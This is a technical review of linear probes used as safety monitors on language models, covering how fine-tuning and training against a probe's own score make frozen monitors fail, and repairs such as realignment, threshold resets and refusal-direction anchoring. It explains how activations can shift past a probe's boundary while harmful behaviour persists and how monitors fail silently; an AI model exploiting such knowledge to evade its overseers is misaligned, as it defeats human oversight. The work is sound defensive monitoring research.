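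Training can also destroy information in the activations. Dingeto tried a loss that pulled each activation towards a reconstruction of it from a short text description. The reconstruction left out some of the activation's information, and training gradually removed that information from the model's activations. Newly trained probes then failed as well, at every loss strength tested, while the model's perplexity didn't change.

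### Using a probe's score as the training signal

In all of these experiments the probe only observed the training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* instead fine-tuned models to lower a probe's score. With a single linear probe, the loss is

L = mean over t of max(0, 1 + z(h_t)) + β · KL(p_base ‖ p_θ).

Here h_t is the activation at token t of an answer the model has just generated, and z is the probe's score, which is positive for harmful content. The first term reaches zero once every token scores −1 or lower. The second term, weighted by β, is a KL anchor that penalises the model for changing its predictions on ordinary instructions.

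The harmfulness experiments used Mistral 7B Instruct, which has no built-in moderation, and a copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose refusal behaviour the researchers had removed. They trained LoRA adapters for 50 steps, either keeping the probe frozen or updating it after every step using the current model's activations on the same labelled examples.

When models were trained against a frozen probe, the probe's term in the loss fell to zero, but the models kept complying with harmful requests. Their harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on StrongREJECT's scale of 0 to 1. The activations for harmful and harmless answers had shifted together until the harmful ones lay on the safe side of the probe's boundary. The two classes were still separable, so the signal had moved but was not lost.

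Continuously updated probes reduced harmful compliance much further, but the models almost never refused outright. They often reinterpreted the request as something harmless or produced broken text. When asked how to make a bomb, for example, the Llama model gave a recipe for a "bomb" dish. In a similar experiment on honesty with Qwen3-14B, training against updated linear probes raised the model's honesty score from 0.47 to 0.63 without reducing its general abilities.

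The updated probes rotated by up to about 90° from their starting direction. This doesn't necessarily mean that the activations were completely reorganised, because probe weights can differ widely even when the model hasn't changed. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained ten probes on different samples of the same data from one unchanged model, and the average cosine between them was 0.25, an angle of about 76°. Much of the 90° rotation may therefore lie in directions that hardly affect the scores.

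After training the model against updated probes, the researchers fitted new linear probes and tested them on held-out examples. The table shows the new probes' AUC at the best layer.

| | Mistral 7B, harmfulness | Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | Qwen3-14B, dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| After training against linear probes | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| After training against sets of 16 nonlinear probes | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

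Fresh probes did equally well on models trained against a frozen linear probe, with an AUC of 0.88 for Mistral and 0.90 for Llama. The information was still present in both regimes, and only the frozen probe could no longer detect it.

These AUCs are evidence against erasure, but weaker evidence that monitoring works on the trained model in use. The test answers came from existing datasets or from the model before training, so the probes were never evaluated on the trained model's own writing. Choosing the best layer can also hide losses at other layers, and a fresh probe's accuracy may be too insensitive to detect change. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) fitted linear probes for 164 concepts throughout a pretraining run. Their median accuracy was already 99.8% at the first trained checkpoint and 99.9% at the end, although other measurements of the same concepts kept changing.

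### Incidental drift and drift under pressure

Ordinary fine-tuning moves activations along a monitor's direction w only as a by-product, because w doesn't appear in the loss. When the loss includes the probe's score, that term's gradient with respect to an activation points along w wherever the score is above −1. Each training step then pushes activations along w, whereas a random movement would usually have only a small component in that direction.

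Training a model to lower a fixed monitor's score can defeat the monitor, because the score can fall without the behaviour improving. That a frozen probe works well after ordinary fine-tuning, as in Tsatsos's tests, is therefore no evidence that it would keep working after training against its own score. After such training, developers need to measure the behaviour in some other way, since fewer alarms could mean that the model has improved or that the monitor has stopped working.

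The training pressure against a probe can also be weak. Wehner and Fritz trained Gemma-3-1B on toxic online comments using either supervised fine-tuning or DPO. The supervised fine-tuning added a penalty equal to the toxicity probability from a frozen probe. In DPO, either a probe or a text classifier chose the preferred and rejected answers, so the probe affected only the choice of training data. Before training, 22% to 23% of the model's responses were toxic.

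| Training | Toxic responses afterwards | AUC of training probe | AUC of separate frozen probes | AUC of retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| DPO, text classifier chose the answers | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe chose the answers | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |

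The penalty lowered the training probe's AUC by about 0.03, far less than the frozen-probe results above might suggest. But it also barely changed the model's behaviour, with 35 toxic responses out of 100 instead of 38. Wehner and Fritz suspect that the probe's scores fell while their order stayed much the same, in which case the AUC would understate the damage to a monitor with a fixed threshold.

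They also conclude that DPO with a probe keeps toxicity more readable than DPO with a text classifier. I would not put much weight on this comparison because it comes from a single run of each method.

After DPO with the classifier, the retrained probes did worse than the frozen ones, which shouldn't happen when there is plenty of data. Only 11% of that model's responses were toxic, so the study's usual probe training set of 500 responses would contain about 55 toxic ones.

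### Co-trained heads

Developers could also train a model so that a property stays easy to read, but a high AUC wouldn't show that the model uses that property. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, a probe recovered the right answer for 225 of the 272 questions that the final Pythia-1.4B model got wrong. In a stricter test, which used differently worded prompts for fitting and testing, a probe recovered it for only 14% of the errors. A monitor that reads a property the model doesn't use could stay accurate while the model's behaviour depends on something else. To test whether the model uses the property, researchers change the activation and check whether the output changes.

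Dingeto's method, RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), attaches linear classifiers called heads to a hidden layer and trains them together with the model. The loss is

L = L_LM + λ · L_heads(h, y),

where L_LM is the usual loss for predicting text, h is the activation, y is the content that should stay readable, and λ sets the weight of the heads. Because the labels come from outside the model, the model can lower the second term only by making h more informative about y or by exploiting a flaw in the targets.

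Dingeto continued pretraining Pythia-160M on 500 million tokens with heads at layer 6. In the main tests, the heads had to predict which of K common words had appeared in the recent text. Dingeto measured the harm to language modeling as the increase in L_LM, in nats, over a control model that had the same training without heads. An increase of 0.01 nats raises perplexity by about 1%. The AUC comes from independent probes because the heads and the model could adapt to each other.

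| Words to keep readable | Weight λ | Cost in nats | Increase in perplexity | AUC of independent probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | – | – | – | 0.77–0.80 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 0.047 | 5% | 1.00 |
| 64 | 1.0 | 0.064 | 7% | 0.95–0.97 |
| 64, balanced loss | 0.1 | 0.010 | 1% | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512, balanced loss | 1.0 | 0.14–0.20 | 15–22% | 0.97–0.99 |

The balanced loss gives more weight to the rare cases in which a word is present. Without it, the heads for 512 words reached a low loss by always predicting "absent", and independent probes showed no gain in readability. With 64 words and the balanced loss, the performance penalty was too small to distinguish from zero over three seeds (95% interval −0.015 to 0.034).

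The benefit disappears if later training leaves out the heads. After 250 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, the AUC of fresh probes for the 64 words had fallen from about 0.99 to 0.84, and after 2,000 steps it was 0.80, close to the control. Applying the head loss at every tenth step kept the AUC at about 0.87. A developer who releases a RECAP model can't assume that the content will stay readable once customers fine-tune the model.

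RECAP also doesn't keep an old probe valid. The heads change along with the model, and Dingeto fits new probes for every measurement, so a monitor from before the training could still become inaccurate. The model may not use the information that RECAP makes readable, either. When Dingeto replaced the activation that the heads read, the model's behaviour barely changed, with an effect of about 0.003. A model monitored for harmfulness might therefore store a readable label for the heads but use other information to decide how to answer.

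### Holding a refusal direction in place

The refusal direction is a better candidate for content that the model uses, because strengthening it makes chat models refuse and removing it makes them comply. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, found that it drifts throughout fine-tuning, and most sharply in the first epoch (one pass through the training data). Their method, ProCon, adds the penalty

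α · Σ |r · x − r · x₀|

to the usual loss. Here r is the original model's refusal direction at a given layer, scaled to length 1, x is the current activation, and x₀ is the original model's activation for the same token. The sum runs over all layers and all tokens of the training answers.

They fine-tuned three chat models on reasoning problems and general dialogue. A light penalty throughout training (α of 0.1 or 0.2) preserved the gains on the reasoning task, while a strong one (1 or 2) made the models safer but reduced those gains. They therefore tried a strong penalty for the first few epochs, followed by ordinary fine-tuning. The table gives the share of harmful requests and jailbreaks that succeeded, with accuracy on the reasoning task in brackets.

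| | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 6% (42%) | 6% (74%) | 19% (63%) |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61% (66%) | 71% (77%) | 69% (75%) |
| Light penalty throughout | 29% (66%) | 63% (76%) | 36% (75%) |
| Strong penalty early on | 20% (66%) | 38% (77%) | 34% (76%) |
| Strong early penalty and 1,000 safety examples | 13% (67%) | 9% (76%) | 18% (76%) |

The safety examples alone don't explain the last row, because ordinary fine-tuning with the same examples still left an attack success rate of 35% on LLaMA2. The success rates are approximate, since any reply without a stock refusal phrase counts as a successful attack.

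Du and colleagues show that the penalty keeps the refusal direction r closer to its original orientation, but they didn't test a frozen monitor. In principle, if the probe's direction w points along r, the penalty directly limits how far the probe's score can change. A probe that points elsewhere gets less protection. The penalty also covers tokens in mostly harmless training answers, so activations might still move on the harmful prompts where a monitor has to work.

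In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) protect several refusal directions at once. They freeze the model's weights, train small edits to its activations, and penalise the part of each edit that lies in the space spanned by those directions. After Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained this way on ten harmful examples, attacks from one benchmark succeeded less than 1% of the time, compared with 70.5% after LoRA. Accuracy on school mathematics was lower, at 67% compared with 76% after LoRA. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of editing activations instead of weights.

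Their penalty is also less suited to protecting a frozen probe, because it compares the activation just before an edit with the activation just after it at the same layer, rather than comparing the edited activation with the original model's. An edit at layer 10 could therefore change the refusal component at layer 20 without any penalty at layer 20.

Even if the refusal direction stays in place, the fine-tuned model may rely on it less or at a different layer. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that the layer where the refusal direction was found could change during fine-tuning. Adding the original direction at the new layer of a medical version of Llama-2-7B-chat made one automated attack succeed almost 90% less often. The fine-tuned model could evidently still respond to the original direction, but this result doesn't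 establish how much the model used it without the intervention.

### KL anchors

A KL anchor constrains the model's predictions instead of its activations. It protects behaviour on the texts developers apply it to, but Nielsen and Marconato proved that a model can produce similar predictions from different activations. In the experiments on training against probes, the loss included a KL anchor and the models kept their general abilities, yet the activations still moved across the frozen probe's boundary. That training rewarded such movement, so an anchor might protect a probe better during ordinary fine-tuning.

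*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) uses a narrower anchor that keeps the fine-tuned model's confidence close to the original's on only a small set of safety-related tokens. This preserves refusals while leaving the model freer to learn its new task. Both kinds of anchor preserve the model's behavior on the anchored texts, but neither requires the internal information behind that behavior to stay where a probe can read it.

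## Repairing a monitor without new labels

If fine-tuning has only shifted or rotated the activations, developers can often repair a monitor with unlabelled text. The old probe already encodes which prompts are harmful, so developers only need to find out where the activations have moved. The table lists the remedies roughly from least to most demanding, with the kinds of change each can undo.

| Remedy | Data needed | Common shift | Stretched coordinates | Rotation | Erasure |
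|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset the threshold | Harmless prompts, run through the successor | Yes | False-positive rate only | False-positive rate only | No |
| Recompute means and standard deviations | Unlabelled prompts, run through the successor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Realign | Unlabelled prompts, run through both models | Yes | Only with a non-orthogonal map | Yes | No |
| Refit on a few labels | Tens of labelled prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes, but less precisely | No |
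| Retrain | Hundreds of labelled prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only at another layer or token, or with another type of probe |

Recomputed means and standard deviations should come from the same prompts as the originals. If they come from live traffic, a change in what users ask will look like a change in the model.

### Resetting the threshold

To get a false-positive rate of 5%, developers score harmless prompts on the fine-tuned model and choose the threshold that 5% of them exceed. This requires no harmful examples, and it may not require labels either, because nearly all traffic is harmless. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a threshold that flags 1% of all traffic flags between 0.9% and 1.0% of the harmless prompts.

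The harmless prompts used to set a monitor's threshold must resemble those it will see in use. Alpman and Altun transferred harmfulness probes between models and set the threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate on harmless prompts from a prompt-injection dataset. The transferred probes then raised false alarms on 31% of the safe prompts in XSTest, many of which contain alarming words. Probes trained directly on the new model did almost as badly, at 27%, so the transfer wasn't the main cause.

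The threshold was then set on half of XSTest's 250 safe prompts and tested on the other half. The median false-positive rate across splits was 5.0%, and the monitor caught 81% of the unsafe prompts. Targeting a lower false-positive rate takes more data. With 125 calibration prompts, a threshold aimed at a 1% rate depends on the one or two highest scores, and in about one split in 20 the actual rate was 4.5% or more.

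A new threshold would repair most of the failures that Shire and Kim found on released models, but it can't restore a lower AUC.

### Realignment step by step

Realignment assumes that one map relates the two models' activations on all text. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a set of anchor prompts, which need no labels.
2. Run them through both models and record the activations at the probe's layer and token position. Call these x_i for the base model and y_i for the successor.
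3. Subtract each model's average activation, μ for the base model and μ′ for the successor.
4. Fit a matrix A so that A(y_i − μ′) is as close as possible to x_i − μ.
5. Fold the map into the probe. The realigned score is w·(μ + A(y − μ′)) + b, which is the same as using the weights w′ = Aᵀw and the constant b′ = b + w·μ − w′·μ′.
6. Reset the threshold on harmless prompts.

After step 5 the monitor is still a single weighted sum, so it takes no more compute to run than before. Developers need the base model, or at least its saved activations on the anchor prompts.

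The three common ways to fit A all use two matrices computed from the centred activations, M = Σ(x_i − μ)(y_i − μ′)ᵀ and C = Σ(y_i − μ′)(y_i − μ′)ᵀ.

- Least squares gives A = MC⁻¹. Together with the centring, this is the general affine map with the smallest squared error on the anchors. The inverse exists only if there are more anchors than coordinates.
- Ridge regression gives A = M(C + λI)⁻¹. The added term penalises large entries in A, so the fit works with any number of anchors.
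- Orthogonal Procrustes allows only rotations and reflections. It takes the singular value decomposition M = USVᵀ and sets A = UVᵀ.

Suppose a base model's activations have two coordinates, and four anchor prompts produce (10, 0), (−10, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The probe reads only the second coordinate, with w = (0, 1) and b = 0, so its scores are 0, 0, 1 and −1. An update then rotates all activations by 37° and shifts them by (2, 1). The four activations become (10, 7), (−6, −5), (1.4, 1.8) and (2.6, 0.2). The frozen probe gives scores of 7, −5, 1.8 and 0.2, which mostly reflect the old first coordinate.

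After centring, M has rows (160, 120) and (−1.2, 1.6). Procrustes turns M into a matrix A with rows (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), which is the reverse rotation. Folding A into the probe gives w′ = (−0.6, 0.8) and b′ = 0.4, and the four scores are again 0, 0, 1 and −1.

The next table compares the three maps on this update and on another that also doubles the second coordinate before rotating. It shows the size of each recovered coordinate relative to its original size, so 1.00 is a perfect repair.

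| Map | Rotation only: first, second coordinate | Doubling and rotation: first, second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 2.00 |
| Ridge with λ = 2 | 0.99, 0.50 | 0.99, 0.80 |
| Least squares | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |

Procrustes can't undo the doubling. Ridge regression shrinks the second coordinate, which has smaller values, much more than the first. After a pure rotation, it multiplies each coordinate by v/(v + λ), where v is the sum of the anchors' squared values along that coordinate. This factor is 200/202 for the first coordinate and 2/4 for the second. A probe that reads only the second coordinate would keep its AUC, since all its scores would halve. But a probe with equal weights on both coordinates would tilt by 18° towards the first.

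Least squares looks best only because the example has no noise and more anchors than coordinates. With 600 anchors and 4,096 coordinates, infinitely many maps fit the anchors perfectly, and most of them would fit other prompts badly.

### Repairs after training

Duan tested realignment on 216 cells from the benchmark of frozen probes, covering all four monitors and three updates. The anchor prompts didn't overlap with the test prompts. Realignment repaired all 111 cells in which the frozen probe had lost enough AUC to need repair. The privacy monitor needed repair in 51 of its 54 cells, compared with 27 for harmfulness, 24 for high-stakes and 9 for refusal-compliance.

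Duan counted a probe as repaired if it recovered half the lost AUC or its AUC rose above 0.70. This standard is lenient, since a probe that fell from 0.99 to 0.93 and came back to 0.96 would qualify. The reported recoveries were much better than the standard required. Realigned privacy probes had AUCs of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 on the base model, and realigned harmfulness probes had AUCs of 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951. These are the best label-free results for each update, so they may be slightly optimistic. Duan also doesn't specify which type of map produced them.

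Two controls show that the repair depended on the true correspondence between the models. Duan replaced the fitted map with a random rotation and, separately, fitted a map to pairs in which the base and successor activations came from different prompts. The probes performed much worse with either map than with no repair. Centring can't explain the recovery either, because it doesn't change a linear probe's AUC.

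The experiment provides less evidence about the other remedies. Duan's sequence puts score calibration after realignment, but calibration was very unlikely to pass a test based on AUC. The grid also doesn't show whether the old thresholds worked after realignment.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto restored the failed probes in all nine cases with an affine map fitted on about 7,000 pairs of activations. In three of these cases, Dingeto also tried simpler maps. Corrections of rank 1 or 4 recovered almost none of the lost accuracy, so the drift wasn't confined to a few directions. A pure rotation recovered about half, and recovering nearly all of it took a non-orthogonal change of rank 16 to 64.

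The models had only 256 coordinates, so a rank of 16 to 64 is a substantial part of the space. Only one of the three cases compared a model with a later version of itself. The other two compared models trained from different random starting points, so they provide little evidence about fine-tuning.

Realignment also has a hard limit, because no map can restore information that training has removed from the activations.

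### Why a better fit can give a worse probe

Dingeto's results favour flexible maps, but Alpman and Altun found that rotations transferred probes best. They trained probes on one model and applied them to another, using all 30 ordered pairs of six models from four families. They used sentences from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, as anchors.

For each type of map, the table shows the cosine similarity between predicted and actual activations on held-out anchors, and the AUC of difference-of-means probes after transfer. The AUCs summarise four tasks: harmful requests, XSTest, TruthfulQA and telling hard mathematics problems from easy ones.

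| Map | Anchor fit, 20,000 anchors | Probe AUC, 600 anchors | Probe AUC, 20,000 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.65 | 0.882 | 0.891 |
| Ridge regression | 0.80 | 0.867 | 0.870 |
| Procrustes plus a small neural network | 0.77 | 0.868 | 0.868 |
| Kernel ridge regression (nonlinear) | 0.81 | 0.856 | 0.875 |
| Neural network alone | 0.79 | 0.842 | 0.849 |

Procrustes transferred the probe better than every other map, even though it fitted the anchors least closely. A shortage of anchors can't be the whole reason, because Procrustes still transferred the probe best with 20,000 anchors.

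Alpman and Altun attribute the result to the shrinkage in the two-coordinate example. A flexible map minimises its error on the anchors, and 97% of the anchors' variance lay in the top quarter of directions, so the map can shrink the remaining directions without adding much error. Ridge regression kept about 88% of the signal in the top quarter but only 12% in the bottom quarter. The probes relied on some of the lost signal. About 40% of a target-trained probe's squared weight lay outside the top quarter for the mathematics task, and about 20% for TruthfulQA. Procrustes can't shrink any direction that the anchors cover.

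Least squares adds to the ridge penalty's shrinkage by shrinking directions on which the two models agree poorly. If matching coordinates have a correlation of 0.3, a change of one standard deviation in one predicts a change of only 0.3 standard deviations in the other. Low-variance directions matched less well between these models, so even an unpenalised map would shrink them more than high-variance ones.

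The probes were damaged less than the change in their direction suggests. With 20,000 anchors, the transferred probe had a cosine of 0.43 with the target model's own class difference under Procrustes and 0.09 under ridge regression, but the distance between the classes fell only from 2.17 to 1.96 standard deviations.

These results don't necessarily carry over to fine-tuning. A base model and its successor share most of their weights, so even their low-variance directions may match closely, and a flexible map would then tend to shrink them less. Dingeto also had about 27 anchor pairs per coordinate, whereas Alpman and Altun had fewer than one with 600 anchors and between 5 and 8 with 20,000. Dingeto's anchors were presumably the same kind of story as the test texts, so a map that fit the anchors well would also preserve the information the probes use.

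With 600 anchors, Procrustes can map at most 599 directions, and it sets everything outside them to zero. For unrelated models there is no better default, but a successor probably still uses nearly the same coordinates as the base model. Developers could therefore penalise the difference between A and the identity matrix, instead of the size of A, so that directions the anchors don't cover stay unchanged. Alpman and Altun's comparison can't test this because it uses unrelated models.

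*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) describes a flexible map, a small neural network that predicts each layer of one model from a weighted mixture of the other model's layers. Over 42 pairs of models, it predicted activations better than the alternatives tested, and it also transferred a hallucination probe better. Those alternatives included linear regression but not orthogonal Procrustes, so the result doesn't contradict Alpman and Altun's.

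A map can fit the anchors better and still produce a worse probe, so developers can't choose a map by its fit alone. A small labelled test set is a safer guide.

### The choice of anchor prompts

The content of the anchors mattered more than their number. Going from 600 to 20,000 SQuAD sentences raised the AUC across the four main tasks by about 0.01. But when Alpman and Altun replaced 600 SQuAD sentences with 600 texts split evenly between prose, code, dialogue and non-English text, the AUC on an unfamiliar set of prompt injections rose from 0.78 to 0.89, while the AUC on the four main tasks barely changed.

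Using unlabelled prompts from the monitor's own domain as anchors raised the AUC over the four tasks further, from 0.878 to 0.902. The largest gain was on TruthfulQA, from 0.81 to 0.86. Part of the TruthfulQA gain may come from the format, because the anchors used the same template as the test questions. A sample of real traffic is therefore a sensible source of anchors, if the developers are allowed to store it.

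### Probes that transfer well

The choice of probe mattered more than the choice between Procrustes and ridge regression. Across Alpman and Altun's four tasks, difference-of-means probes had an AUC about 0.05 higher after transfer than logistic probes. On XSTest, in the first 12 pairs they tested, the difference-of-means probe had an AUC of 0.97 and the logistic probe 0.91. Over all 30 pairs, with thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate, the difference-of-means probe caught 81% of unsafe prompts and the logistic probe 51%.

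The difference of means isn't always the most accurate probe on the model it was fitted on. In Alpman and Altun's tests on TruthfulQA, a probe with a small covariance adjustment had an AUC of 0.93 on its own model, well above the difference of means, but transferred slightly worse. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied the same range of directions in three models. The direction that best steered the model towards a concept was closer to the difference of means than the direction that best detected it. Their probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance after transfer with a linear map fitted on neutral text.

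Developers who tune a logistic probe by cross-validation on the base model risk choosing too little regularisation for it to transfer well. More training data doesn't necessarily help. When Alpman and Altun fixed a weak level of regularisation and raised the number of TruthfulQA training examples from 30 to 300, the probe's AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.89 on the source model but fell from 0.72 to 0.62 after transfer. The extra data had apparently let the probe rely on directions that were predictive only in the source model.

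The unfamiliar prompt injections were the exception. With mixed anchors, logistic probes had an AUC of 0.94 on them after transfer, compared with 0.89 for the difference of means.

Averaging probes from several models also helped. Alpman and Altun rotated difference-of-means probes from the other model families into the target model, scaled them to equal length and averaged them. This raised the AUC by 0.006 on XSTest, 0.012 on the mathematics task and 0.018 on TruthfulQA, which closed 38% to 46% of the remaining gap to a probe trained on the target. Adding a second family helped more than adding a third. Averaging probably works by cancelling errors specific to each family, so averaging over versions of a single model may help less.

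### Relative representations

Another approach is to describe each prompt in a way that depends less on the model's coordinates. Relative representations, which Moschella and colleagues introduced in 2023, replace an activation x with a list of its similarities to a fixed set of reference activations a₁, …, a_k. The angle-based probe that Bakker and Louizos tested on fine-tuned models is one example. It uses the angles

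r_j = arccos(x·a_j / (|x||a_j|)),

computed after joining the activations from several layers into one long vector.

The table below shows the change in AUC after Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models with LoRA on refusals. "Old" reference activations came from the original model, and "new" ones came from running the reference prompts through the fine-tuned model.

| Model and training examples | Standard probe | Angles, six layers, old | Angles, six layers, new | Angles, one layer, old | Angles, one layer, new |
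|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, 256 | −0.097 | −0.033 | −0.032 | −0.068 | −0.040 |
| 3B, 512 | −0.080 | −0.036 | −0.065 | −0.040 | −0.026 |
| 7B, 256 | −0.081 | −0.003 | −0.004 | −0.130 | −0.067 |
| 7B, 512 | −0.051 | −0.004 | −0.009 | −0.065 | −0.033 |

One-layer angle probes with old references did worse than standard probes on the 7B model, so much of the six-layer probe's advantage over the standard probe may come from combining layers.

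The table also suggests, as Dingeto's results do, that rotation is only part of how fine-tuning changes activations. If fine-tuning had simply rotated all activations, new reference activations would have rotated too, and the loss would have disappeared. The new references halved the loss of the one-layer probes on the 7B model, but they didn't help the six-layer probes and sometimes hurt them.

The evidence on transfer between unrelated models is less consistent. Bakker and Louizos report that their probes kept between 85% and 99% of their above-chance AUC on average, depending on the type of task. For example, a probe for unsafe answers to BeaverTails prompts had an AUC of 0.86 after transfer, compared with 0.95 when trained on the target model. Alpman and Altun tested the same method on their own tasks and found that it kept only about half of the above-chance AUC. Logistic and difference-of-means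 probes both had an AUC of 0.71 with this method, compared with 0.82 for logistic probes and 0.88 for difference-of-means probes with Procrustes.

The reference prompts may explain part of this disagreement. Bakker and Louizos took them from each task's training data, whereas Alpman and Altun used SQuAD sentences for both methods. Alpman and Altun's results show that prompts from the task's domain improve Procrustes, and the same may be true of relative representations. Bakker and Louizos also chose the source probe that had transferred best among their other models. Alpman and Altun's comparison is good evidence for Procrustes when only general text is available, but it doesn't show which method is better with well-chosen prompts. It also doesn't include fine-tuned successors, where the six-layer probe did well.

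Procrustes needs less memory and time to run than the relative representation. In Alpman and Altun's measurements, the folded probe used 7 kilobytes and took about a thousandth of a millisecond per prompt. The relative representation had to read every layer, stored 148 megabytes of reference activations and took about 7 milliseconds.

### Where transfer fails

Transfer works less well when the label depends on how the model behaves. Alpman and Altun tried to detect sycophancy, which they defined as a model changing its answer to match the user's stated opinion. Logistic probes had an AUC of 0.82 when trained on the target model and 0.62 after transfer. Difference-of-means probes fell from 0.78 to 0.71.

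On prompts where the user's opinion conflicted with both models' own answers, the two models did not always give in on the same prompts, and their labels agreed only 70% of the time. A difference-of-means probe had an AUC of 0.91 when scored against its own model's behaviour. Scoring it against the other model's behaviour, while still running it on its own model, lowered the AUC to 0.80, and moving the probe to the other model hardly changed that. Almost all of the loss on these prompts therefore came from the labels. Over all the prompts, however, most of the loss came from the transferred direction.

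The same problem can arise after fine-tuning. If an update changes when a model gives in to users, a perfectly realigned probe may still predict when the base model would have given in. Realignment can't correct this, so developers need new labels for the fine-tuned model's behaviour.

Long inputs caused a different failure. Transferred probes trained on short prompts had AUCs of 0.72 to 0.76 on documents of about 4,000 tokens with hidden instructions. Probes trained directly on the target model, also with short prompts, reached only 0.77, so most of the problem was input length rather than transfer. A text classifier based on word counts, whose training data included long documents, reached 0.84.

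A transfer can also fail even when the target model contains the signal. When Bakker and Louizos transferred a probe for correct mathematical solutions to GPT-OSS-20B, the probe's AUC was 0.52, while one trained on that model reached about 0.79. Probes for trivia questions had transferred to the same model successfully, so success with one monitor doesn't guarantee success with another.

Attackers can widen the gap between a transferred probe and one trained on the target model. Alpman and Altun let an attacker try 20 different endings for each prompt injection. The transferred probe's AUC fell only from 0.99 to 0.95, but at a 1% false-positive rate it caught just 50% of attacks, compared with 83% for the probe trained on the target model.

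### When retraining is cheaper

Retraining the probe is usually better than realigning it if the original labelled prompts still exist and their labels describe the prompts rather than the model's behaviour. Developers run the prompts through the successor and fit a new probe, which takes seconds once the activations are available. Realignment requires running a similar number of prompts through both models. In Duan's tests, retraining recovered nearly all of the lost AUC. Alpman and Altun also recommend retraining whenever the original texts are accessible.

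Realignment is most useful when the labelled data is gone, or when privacy rules or a contract prevent using it. It can also save work when many probes read the same layer, because the same map works for all of them.

Even without the old data, a few new labels may be enough to train a replacement probe. On XSTest, a probe trained on at most four labelled examples from the target model matched one transferred from a single other model. Matching the transferred probe took about 19 examples for harmful requests, 21 for TruthfulQA and 57 for the mathematics task. A probe realigned from a model's own base version would probably be harder to match, because those two models are much more alike.

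Alpman and Altun trained probes on a few target labels with a penalty for moving away from the transferred direction. TruthfulQA was the only one of the four tasks on which these probes, given up to 16 labels, clearly outperformed both the transferred probe and a probe trained on the labels alone.

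## Detecting a stale monitor in use

A stale probe still returns a score for every prompt, so developers have to check whether an update has made it inaccurate. Some checks don't need labels, but they show only that the scores have changed, not whether the monitor still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones.

### What developers can check without labels

The simplest check uses a fixed set of reference prompts. Developers store the monitor's scores for the base model on these prompts, run the same prompts through the fine-tuned model in the same format, and compare the mean, the spread and the share of scores above the threshold. If the mean or the spread has changed, the old threshold is suspect.

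If the reference prompts are ordinary harmless traffic, the share scoring above the threshold is the false-positive rate. At a rate of 1%, about 100 of 10,000 prompts should exceed the threshold, and a rise to 200 is clear evidence that the rate has changed, but with only 500 prompts, a rise from 5 to 10 is weak evidence.

Comparing old and new scores prompt by prompt can reveal changes that leave the mean and spread the same. If two prompts swap scores, for example, the correlation between old and new scores falls. If all the reference prompts keep their order, the AUC on them is unchanged, whatever their labels. If the order has changed, developers need labels to tell whether the monitor got worse. An update can also improve a frozen probe's AUC, as it did for several of the successors that Tsatsos tested.

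An overall average can also hide a change in one kind of prompt, as with the Invoke-WebRequest scripts in the cybersecurity model Foundation-Sec. Fetterman therefore proposes fitting a linear probe on the base model, applying it to the base and fine-tuned models' activations for the same scripts, and comparing the average projections within each family of scripts that use the same command. A family also needs closer testing if removing the command moves the two models' confidence in opposite directions.

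The removal test flagged only Invoke-WebRequest, but Foundation-Sec also missed rewritten scripts from other families. Fetterman intends the method to rank families for testing, not to predict errors on individual scripts.

### A monitor can fail while its scores look normal

Suppose a monitor scores 100,000 prompts a day, 100 of them harmful. The harmful prompts score two standard deviations higher on average than the harmless ones, and the threshold allows 1% false positives. The monitor flags about 999 harmless prompts and 37 harmful ones.

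An update then lowers the harmful prompts' scores until they match those of the harmless prompts, whose scores don't change. The monitor's AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.5, and it now flags 999 harmless prompts and 1 harmful one. But the number of alarms has dropped only from 1,036 to 1,000, which is within normal daily variation, and the average score has fallen by only 0.002 standard deviations. Scores on a reference set of harmless prompts would not change.

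Cao and colleagues found a milder version of this at the end of the chat template, where only the harmful requests moved. A change in the prompts can have a similar effect. Kramár and colleagues tested a linear probe that averages over all tokens. It flagged only 0.5% of very long harmless prompts, but it missed 99% of the attacks hidden in long prompts.

Reviewing a random sample of unflagged traffic wouldn't help much. In the example, 10,000 unflagged prompts would contain about 6 harmful ones before the update and 10 after. Developers can test the monitor far more efficiently on prompts they already know to be harmful.

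### Predicting which monitors to test first

A developer with many monitors and frequent updates may not be able to re-test everything at once. Duan therefore trained models to predict how much AUC each frozen probe in the benchmark would lose, using only information available before the re-test:

- the model, the monitor, the layer, and the type and purpose of the update
- the probe's AUC, calibration error and recall on the base model
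- warning signs derived from these, such as how little the base AUC exceeded 0.75
- the geometry of the base activations, such as the distance between the class averages and the ratio of the variance between classes to the variance within them

Such predictions can work because the same combinations of monitor and layer tend to fail repeatedly. For example, the sets of probes with large drops under LoRA and QLoRA overlapped by about 74%.

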